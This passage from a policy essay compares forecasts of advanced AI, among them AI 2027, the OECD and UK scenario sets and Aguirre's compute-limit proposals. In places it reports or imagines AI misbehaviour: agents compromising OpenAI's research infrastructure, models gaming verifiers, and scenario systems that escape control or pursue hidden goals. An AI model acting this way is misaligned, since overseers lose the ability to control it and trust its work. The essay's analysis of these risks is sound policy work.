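Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of this. In their story, the equivalent of 1.5 million top coders only quadruples the rate of algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain devotes four times as much computing power to experiments as to running Agent-3. The disagreement is about the later, larger multipliers. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speed-up is possible even if a quarter of the original research time can't be shortened, but for a 50-fold speed-up that share can't exceed 2 percent. Agent-4 would have to learn far more from each experiment than people do, or get the same answers from much smaller experiments.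 Kokotajlo and colleagues think superhuman research taste could achieve this, but describe their estimates as highly uncertain.

Takahashi's point that physical experiments take time applies less to AI research, because most AI experiments are computer programs. They run faster on more computers, so money and chips limit their speed.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known alternative view, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing better models, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because it requires new habits, rules and ways of organising work. Factory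 owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

Slow adoption is a weak objection to the first half of *AI 2027*, because every step up to superintelligence happens inside a single company, which can use its own software as soon as it is ready. Slow adoption elsewhere could affect those steps mainly by reducing revenue. *AI 2027* already expects outside institutions to be slow. The American military takes a long time to integrate AI in 2026, and the approval of new medicines is still "excruciatingly slow" in 2028.

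The objection is much stronger against the events of 2028, when a new robot industry is making a million robots a month within a year, about the rate at which America builds cars. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that no industry has converted its factories so fast, but they expect superintelligent managers to guide every worker and supplier by phone. Although those managers could avoid many delays, they would still need machine tools, materials and buildings, which take time to make however good the instructions are.

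Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence brings unlimited power. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. But AI 2027 says its race ending would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe that it is safe.

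In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether anyone will build it soon, and evidence from inside AI companies is directly relevant to that question.

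### AI research at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI researcher exists by August 2027, seven months earlier. The scenario is therefore too early on this point even if OpenAI meets its target, and companies often miss their targets.

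Until June 2026, OpenAI's research agents worked fewer hours in total than its human researchers. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every human workday. This closely resembles January 2027 in the scenario, when every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of agents. But agent hours are a poor measure of progress. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that its scientific output rose in proportion. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more computing power.

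Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) thus nearly tripled in seven months. If they keep growing at that rate, agents will complete 80 percent of such tasks around August 2027. In *AI 2027*, agents reach 80 percent in March 2027 on coding tasks that take a person years. Two data points can't establish a trend, and real research requests are messier than METR's test problems, but these limitations can't easily explain such a large gap in task length.

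The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. Agent-3 would have to do both kinds of work better than the best engineer. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced. Research taste matters in such work, and the story's largest speed-ups depend on it. OpenAI also says that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks disappear, which supports Wiseman's objection.

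Using this many agents is expensive at list prices. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. In the November report the median was $2,400, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays only the running cost, which is presumably lower. The increase shows that a company with its own computers can automate its research on a scale that few outside customers could afford. It doesn't show that general AI is getting more expensive for the same work, because researchers are giving agents more and harder tasks.

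On these figures, OpenAI's researchers in late 2026 appear to use agents more than the story's researchers use Agent-1, but their agents appear able to finish far less work alone than Agent-3. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI drives each new generation without people, "is not happening today."

### How the authors changed their dates

The authors never presented 2027 as a certainty. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalled that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

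In July 2025 the AI 2027 team changed their forecasting model, which made their median date for the superhuman coder a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December 2025 they replaced a graph of the expected growth in task length because they had drawn the original curve incorrectly.

In AI 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything over the course of 2027. The scenario also treats a pace five times faster or slower as plausible, so this could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. If a superhuman coder arrived later than in the story, that would count against its dates, but not against its claim that automated research leads to superintelligence.

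### Slowing down in practice

OpenAI faced a small version of the committee's decision in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for this class of models fell by another 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. A company can evidently slow down work on one dangerous model without slowing down its research as a whole.

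OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, wants to go much further. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. This proposal is nearly the opposite of the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain gains only four months and needs half of the world's AI computing power to stay ahead.

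## Scenarios written for European and British policymakers

*AI 2027* is one story with two endings. Officials who want to test a plan against very different futures need several scenarios, and three sets have appeared since 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) is CFG's set for European policymakers. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is for British ministries, and *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) comes from the OECD. None of the three sets includes a scenario in which general AI works well but costs too much for most uses, although several scenarios include parts of this.

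### Plateau

CFG arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI improves and how many organisations develop the most advanced systems. Plateau combines slow progress with many developers. In this scenario, extra computing power adds little once models have learned from all the good text on the internet, and AI-generated text is a poor and costly substitute. Agents lose track of long tasks, and businesses take years to fit AI into complicated work. Investors stop paying for giant data centres because of political tension and slow returns.

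Agents disappoint because of how developers train them. A model tries a task many times, and a program called a verifier scores each try. For online shopping, it might check whether the right order went through. The method works well for one kind of task, but each kind needs its own verifier, and models often learn to score well without doing the task. This happens even more often when AI writes the verifiers. A company can therefore end up with an excellent bookkeeping agent and be no closer to an agent that can do any office job. By late 2025 in the story, accountants use specialised agents every day, while general ones get sidetracked by irrelevant web pages.

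General agents are also slow and expensive in Plateau, because they have to keep taking pictures of the user's screen. Suppose each picture takes up 1,500 tokens and a task takes 200 steps. A model that reads each picture once processes 300,000 tokens. If it rereads all the earlier pictures at every step, it processes

1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) ≈ 30 million tokens.

At $1 per million tokens, the cost rises from $0.30 to $30. Engineers can avoid most of this increase, for instance by having the agent keep short notes instead of old pictures. The main obstacle in Plateau is that general agents are unreliable, so lower prices alone would not make them common.

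By late 2026, developers lack the data and money to train ever-larger models. They turn to distillation, and capable chat programs start to run offline on phones and laptops. Volunteers and small firms adapt open-weight models to their own languages and trades. In early 2027, the fictional leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt to build a reliable general agent, using five times the computing power of any earlier public model.

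### Two endings with cheap AI

In the ending called "A bright winter", FrontierAI's new agent is only slightly better. AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but users hardly suffer. Open-weight models keep prices low, doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, and tens of millions of people use coding assistants and digital companions. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services have good defences. Investors cautiously return in 2028.

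In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. Rivals hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods, and four months later OmniAI, an American company known for open-weight models, has an equally good model. Because the model can find obscure flaws in software, OmniAI withholds the program that turns it into a reliable agent and adds safeguards against retraining it for crime. Volunteers quickly write their own agent program. In December 2027 a research group removes the safeguards without weakening the model, and uncensored copies spread.

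Criminals then use the copies to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Nobody can recall the copies. In 2028, the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Small firms have to buy protection from companies that sell closed models.

AI is cheap and widely available in both endings, so the world's safety depends heavily on what the freely available models can do and how well prepared potential victims are. OmniAI urges everyone to strengthen their defences, but few do, and smaller organisations suffer most. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web edition of the scenarios, similarly concludes that open-weight models encourage innovation and keep power from concentrating but require strong defences against misuse.

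But the comparison is flawed because "Decentralised mayhem" starts with a breakthrough in general agents. It is therefore no longer a plateau and can't show what cheap narrow AI would do to security. The ban in the story would also miss some powerful models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

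### Plateau's predictions by December 2026

Plateau depended on growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete slowing almost immediately, but that growth has sped up. According to METR's measurements, which the Government Office for Science cites, the length of software task that the best models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It doubled about every three months, faster than in the earlier METR trend that the Centre for Future Generations had noted.

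These are software tasks with clear right answers, though, which is where agents are expected to do best in Plateau. Progress on messier work has been slower, as the mixed record of OpenAI's research agents shows. Hobbs and colleagues also report that in 2025 the best systems could manage only about two minutes' worth of work when operating a computer by looking at its screen, compared with more than two hours' worth in software engineering. General computer use was as weak as Plateau described when CFG wrote the scenario, but the two-minute limit was doubling every four months, so it was a poor reason to expect a lasting plateau.

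Some evidence from 2025 supported the idea that bigger models aren't always better. Hobbs and colleagues discuss GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model. It cost $150 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o, yet users preferred an updated GPT-4o in a public ranking. However, GPT-4.5 scored higher on many tests, and developers found another way to improve models by training them to reason step by step. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that public text written by people may run out before 2030. The data shortage in CFG's Plateau scenario may therefore still happen, but CFG dated it too early.

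Adoption has been closer to the scenario. Only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and within those firms fewer than a third of employees did. Europe has progressed less than in the scenario, where one EU country's top AI company almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders before the end of 2025. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science still named only American and Chinese companies as leading developers.

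### The investment drought

In Plateau, money for large data centres becomes harder to find around the end of 2025, and a general investment drought follows by late 2026. In reality, outside funding for AI companies rose by 40 percent in 2024 and more than 200 percent in 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five American companies with the highest capital spending would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 combined. Neither that figure nor Epoch AI's later worldwide estimate suggests a drought.

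On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). This growth also contradicts Plateau's explanation for the drought, that AI is of too little use to its customers.

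Fortune also reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company doesn't yet have most of this money. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. It can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep providing money. The commitments are evidence of great confidence, but they would also spread the damage to suppliers if funding ran out.

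Investors were already nervous that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the fall partly to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Chip companies' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

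Plateau's investors have much the same worries, but real investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares two weeks after the worst day. Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money, but they can still raise it. CFG was wrong about a funding drought in 2026, but its stock-market crash comes in mid-2027, so it is too early to judge that part.

### The British scores

The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 and replaced them in June 2026. The new set scores five possible versions of 2030 on six scales from 1 to 5:

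| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Capability refers to the best general systems. Distribution covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, how close open-weight models come to it, and how affordable the best systems are. Security is high if AI does what its operators intend and defences contain most misuse. Displacement measures how far AI replaces workers instead of helping them, so a high score is bad for many of them. Cooperation refers to cooperation between countries.

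The scores compare outcomes that seemed plausible for 2030, so even a score of 1 can mean a lot of change. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in software engineering and does well-defined office tasks as well as a competent human assistant. It remains weak at strategy, negotiation, open-ended work and coming up with new ideas.

AI has already partly overcome the limit on new ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long a basic kind of logic problem takes to solve, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The limit could still hold in fields where nobody can check answers as reliably. Even if it does, the slowest British scenario is far from a world of narrow AI.

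### Where general AI is scarce

The distribution score is a poor guide to price because it combines cost with market power and openness. Transformation Economy scores 1 because two American companies hold nearly the whole market, yet an AI system there costs far less than a person who does the same job. The narratives give a clearer picture of cost and access:

| Scenario | The best systems | What most users have | Main limits on automation |
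|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Affordable, because companies compete on price | Affordable systems, mostly through the cloud | Law, public opposition and unreliable AI |
| Open Frontier | Scarce, because they need too much computing power | Cheaper open-weight models | AI's limited abilities, slow organisations and security fears |
| Augmented Growth | Partly rationed, because computing power is short | Other capable systems | Law, custom and a shortage of computing power |
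| Transformation Economy | Very expensive for some uses, such as heavy research | Cheap systems from two companies | Some limits from cost and computing power |
| Take-Off | Withheld from the public at first | Cheap systems about six months behind | Few, apart from some computing shortages |

Open Frontier and Augmented Growth are the closest to costly general AI. In Open Frontier, a conflict disrupts chip supplies after 2028. The best closed systems need so much computing power that most businesses switch to open-weight models, which are good enough for almost everything they do. As in the costly-general scenario, there is an expensive top tier and a cheap lower one, but here the cheap models are also general, and firms often let them act with considerable autonomy. Criminals also use these models, and a few of the models escape their operators' control, which explains the scenario's low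 security score.

In Augmented Growth, general AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. Demand for it grows faster than electricity grids and data centres, so organisations have to choose where to use it. If data centres can run 10 million agents but employers would use 30 million at running cost, the price rises until employers want no more than 10 million. People keep doing the work for which an agent isn't worth the higher price.

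General AI can therefore be expensive to buy even when it is cheap to run. This scarcity would probably be temporary, because companies could profit from the high prices by building more data centres. It would last longest where planning rules or a lack of electricity prevented them from building.

In Slow Burn, AI is limited for reasons other than cost. The Government Office for Science specifies that computing power doesn't hold back adoption, and a stock-market fall in 2028 leads companies to compete on price, which makes AI more affordable. This is plausible for as long as the existing chips last. If a chip costs $30,000 and runs for four years, its owner must earn $0.86 an hour to recover the purchase price, plus perhaps $0.10 for electricity. After that purchase, any price above $0.10 an hour is better than leaving the chip idle. A funding crisis could therefore make AI cheaper for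 several years even though it delayed better models, so it is unlikely to lead to costly general AI.

The Government Office for Science also doubts that a fall in AI shares would be as severe as the crash of 2008, because companies often pay for AI investment out of retained earnings. This is a good argument about large, profitable technology companies, but it is much less reassuring about Anthropic, given its operating loss and commitments.

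### The combination nobody wrote

The Government Office for Science warns that general AI could become expensive. As systems cost more to develop and organisations come to depend on them, prices could rise steeply, and the best AI could end up with wealthy people, companies and states. But none of the five scenarios develops this possibility. A scenario with costly general AI would need high capability and low adoption, whereas every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4.

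This gap follows from the set's assumptions. The scenarios generally assume that people will use AI more as it improves, and those with high adoption and displacement assume that AI becomes significantly cheaper than a person for the same job. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that high capability and low adoption could coincide, particularly if access is very limited. But an official who tests a policy only against the five published futures won't learn how it would work if general AI were excellent and few organisations could afford it. A health service, for example, might plan to have AI handle complicated cases and then find that it could pay for only a few.

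The UK's Department of Health and Social Care narrowed the range further when it adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed AI would be advanced and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That is defensible given how quickly AI has improved, but it left out Open Frontier, the only scenario in which most businesses prefer cheap open-weight models to the best closed ones. A hospital that must keep patient data on its own computers would have good reason to study that scenario.

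### Similar AI, different effects on jobs

The AI is almost identical in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but displacement is rated 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people still set goals, review results and deal with clients. Shortages of computing power slow automation, many new jobs appear, and unemployment stays stable.

In Transformation Economy, more efficient algorithms and larger supplies of energy and chips make AI much cheaper to run. Firms that automate quickly take business from slower ones, which pushes the slower ones to automate too. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. The cost of running general AI thus partly determines how it affects employment. But comparing the two scenarios can't show how much cost matters by itself, because they also differ in law, custom and international cooperation.

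In Augmented Growth, the British economy could expand by as much as a third during the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. In Transformation Economy, productivity rises sharply but growth falls, because people without jobs spend less and much of the profit from AI goes to foreign companies.

Sytsma's model implies the opposite, partly because it includes neither unemployment nor a foreign supplier that collects the profits. Transformation Economy is a useful correction for a country that has to buy its AI from abroad, but it probably exaggerates the damage because the Government Office for Science deliberately left out any response by the UK government. Taxes and public spending could restore some of the lost demand.

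### Take-Off and the six-month delay

In Take-Off, the best systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. A partnership between the American government and the leading American companies controls these systems, and the government gets each new one first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) get limited access several months later, and the public waits several more months. The main developers have stopped publishing open-weight models, partly to prevent misuse.

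The best systems are scarce because their owners withhold them. The public's systems are about six months behind, but they can still replace many workers and cost much less than human labour. Unemployment rises above recession levels even though most employers never use the newest model. Withholding that model mainly affects who holds power, since the partnership can use millions of the most capable AI workers to extend its lead.

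A six-month delay matters more when AI improves faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a system six months behind the best can handle tasks about 55 percent as long. If it doubles every three months, as it roughly did between March 2024 and February 2026, the older system can handle tasks a quarter as long. The AI available to the public may therefore fall further behind in ability even if the delay stays at six months.

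Take-Off also resembles the race ending of *AI 2027*, but its events happen about two years later. The leading system acquires hidden goals during training, and officials who fear losing to China dismiss the warning signs. By 2030 the system controls critical systems, and people approve most of its recommendations without fully understanding them.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues cover what AI can do, and say little about what it will cost or who will control it. They published in February 2026, using evidence up to October 2025. Their four scenarios extend METR's trend in software tasks in different ways, again counting tasks that AI completes half the time:

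| Scenario | Assumed trend | Length of task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then no change | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 percent faster than the last | More than a month |

A day here means 24 hours of human work, so "2 days" is more than a normal working week and "24 days" is more than 14 working weeks. METR estimates that AI could already do 12-hour software tasks in the month the paper appeared, three times the level that the stalled scenario gives for 2030. Even if task length doubled only every seven months, it would reach the slower scenario's "2 days" around April 2027. Progress could still slow, but it would have to slow abruptly to keep software agents at 2-day tasks until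 2030.

In "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of the stalled scenario, developers train AI to solve harder problems in limited fields, such as coding, mathematical proof, medical diagnosis and materials design. The skills don't carry over to other fields, and the systems can't combine many steps to reach a larger goal. Of all the scenarios in the three sets, this variant is the closest to a world of narrow AI. As in Plateau, general AI is missing because nobody can build it.

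Most of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected AI abilities in 2030 to fall between the slowing and continuing scenarios, though with little confidence. They were also unsure whether general systems would dominate or specialised models would prove more effective. Hobbs and colleagues consider a mixture plausible, with powerful general systems alongside excellent models for particular fields. How much work would go to each kind depends on their costs, which Hobbs and colleagues don't try to predict.

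## Proposals to keep autonomous general AI out of use by law

Laws could produce much the same world as the OECD's narrow-tool variant even if developers knew how to build general AI. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets out such laws in detail. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, but he wrote the essay in his own name. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and to keep autonomous general AI out of use until somebody can guarantee that people control it. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, a broad term that includes narrow machines that act alone, such as a program that bids in auctions.

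### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the most dangerous AI would be strongly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight, strongly general if it can do a wide range of work, including tasks it wasn't trained for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts. People have all three properties, so a machine that also had them could replace people outright. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and the protein program AlphaFold is intelligent but not general. Aguirre counts GPT-4, a language model from 2023, as general but not autonomous or expert-level.

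He sorts systems into five risk tiers:

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, human control and a permanent off-switch |
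| RT-4 | Above a limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. In RT-3 it must include guarantees, which for Aguirre means a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. The law would therefore allow a system with all three properties if its developer could meet this standard. Aguirre doesn't think developers can meet it with current methods. He hopes they will one day prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always shut a system down.

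The tiers are an imperfect measure of danger. Aguirre classes MuZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as both general and intelligent, which puts it in RT-2. An expert system for designing viruses might reach only RT-1, because it is narrow and never acts. Aguirre recognises this and suggests a higher tier for especially risky uses.

### The limits on computing power

Regulators can disagree about whether a system is general, but they can count operations. Aguirre proposes a limit of 10²⁷ operations on all the computing that goes into a model's output, and a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second on running it. A cluster of chips working at the speed limit would reach the total in

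10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

No model had used that much computing when he wrote in March 2025. Developers would have to report anything above a hundredth of either limit. A cluster at the reporting threshold has about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of its newer B200s, which together cost around $5 million.

The total covers more than one training run. A distilled model's total includes the computing that went into the larger model it learned from, and if two models that each took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train work on the same answer, their combined total exceeds the limit. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the input, so an agent that keeps working from its own earlier outputs keeps adding to its total. If it took 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train, it could run at the speed limit for less than 12 days before a person had to step in, but at a hundredth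 of that speed it could run for three years.

Even so, the speed limit would permit a lot of automation. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers in 2025 assumed about 10²⁵ operations a day. On the same assumptions, one system at Aguirre's limit could do the work of about 6 million people, and a company could run several unconnected systems. Aguirre concedes that limits this high probably wouldn't prevent general AI that disrupts society. He wants the limits mainly to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on liability and licensing to address other risks.

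Only a few companies would have to cooperate to enforce the limits. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre wants AI chips to stop working unless a remote "governor" keeps renewing their permission. The governor would track how much computing a customer does, but would not have access to the data or the model. It could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 150 kilometres away.

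The United States would first ask companies to pause any training run above the limit, and would require licensing and secure chips within about a year. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and other countries that make advanced chips or host AI development. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the treaty.

### How liability could make general AI expensive

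A licensing system takes years to set up, so Aguirre wants to change liability law first. Developers are already liable for harm they cause, but the victim usually has to prove fault. For systems with all three properties, he proposes strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it took every precaution. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible for the system. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases would be crimes.

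Ordinary liability would still apply to systems that are weak, narrow, passive or proven safe, and to those that use at most a tenth of the computing limits.

These rules would raise the price of general agents. In the earlier comparison, an agent at $3 a try finished a job for $16.00, while the tool and a person together cost $20.10. Suppose one of the agent's jobs in 10,000 causes $50,000 of damage. If victims can prove fault in a tenth of cases, liability adds 50 cents to the cost of each job, and the agent is still cheaper. Strict liability adds the full $5, which brings the agent's cost to $21.00, so the customer chooses the tool.

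Liability could therefore lead to a costly-general scenario without prohibiting anything. Cheaper computing wouldn't remove the extra $5, but a safer agent would. Liability has the least effect on catastrophic risks, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong mechanism for large-scale risks, and wants courts to be able to halt dangerous work before it causes harm.

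### The Foresight Institute's Tool AI pathway

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* presented a scenario in which the world relies on AI tools until 2035. The tools are advanced but controllable and often narrow, and they speed up progress without replacing human judgement. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek, and wrote the scenario to explore whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The institute offers it as a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction.

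Some people would still be out of work if AI remained a tool. In the scenario, national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens, but poverty remains a problem. Aguirre also expects many people to lose their jobs over a period of years even without AGI, and thinks some form of universal basic income or assets will probably be necessary.

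According to the scenario, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. A reader commenting on the Foresight Institute's announcement had found much less support for a ban on agents, which received one vote out of 39 in a survey on the same forum. A project member replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would keep open the option of building AGI later.

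The two results are compatible, since a person can prefer tools for now and still oppose a permanent ban. Neither is strong evidence of opinion in general, because the survey was small and the interviewees were people willing to help develop a scenario about tools.

### A scientist that doesn't act

A law against autonomous general AI would be easier to accept if a system without autonomy could do most of the same work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for such a system, called Scientist AI. One part produces theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

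The design addresses Yudkowsky's worry about tools that choose explanations for their effects. Developers would train a Scientist AI only to explain data well, regardless of how its answers affected the world, so training would not reward persuasive falsehoods. For extra safety, users could ask it to predict events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist. An election forecast made this way would ignore the effect of its own publication, so the AI would have no reason to skew the forecast to change the result. Bengio and colleagues offer this as a research plan, and the design has yet to be shown to work in practice.

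They see three uses for it: helping human scientists, helping researchers build even more capable AI safely, and guarding against dangerous agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. It would weigh every plausible theory, not only the best one:

P(harm) = sum of [P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)].

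For example, an agent wants to change the settings of a water-treatment plant:

| Theory of how the plant works | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The total risk is 1.04 percent. If the operator accepts at most 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the change, even though the risk is only 0.1 percent under the most likely theory.

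A good guardrail might increase the use of agents, because it could take over part of the checking that makes them expensive. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program to list 1,000 possible actions, query the Scientist AI for the one most likely to succeed, and carry it out.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest that developers make agents less dangerous by confining their knowledge to one field, restricting what they can do, or preventing them from planning far ahead.

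The Scientist AI proposal conflicts with Aguirre's limits on computing power. Its designers expect a Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing, because more computing brings it closer to the single best solution to its training. Aguirre's limits apply to any model, including one that never acts. A government that adopted both ideas would have to decide whether to exempt a very large Scientist AI, and how to distinguish it from a large model that only behaved like one during tests.

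### Why the limits would have to keep falling

A limit on operations restricts abilities only indirectly, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to the most capable systems, he writes, a limit wouldn't be useful for very long. Progress could also be faster. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a limit that starts at 10²⁷ has to change as follows to keep the same abilities out of reach:

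limit after t years = 10²⁷ ÷ gᵗ.

| Years after the start | g = 2.5 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²³ |

With sixfold yearly progress, the limit has to fall tenfold every

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

After about 2.6 years, a developer could reach the originally prohibited level with 10²⁵ operations, the point at which Aguirre's reporting duty begins.

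Aguirre also cites a finding that the cost of the same hardware performance falls by about 30 percent a year. At his price for B200 chips, a cluster that could perform 10²⁷ operations in 116 days would cost about $500 million. Three years later, if algorithms improved sixfold a year, chips worth about $800,000 could train an equally capable model in the same time, and regulators would have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful.

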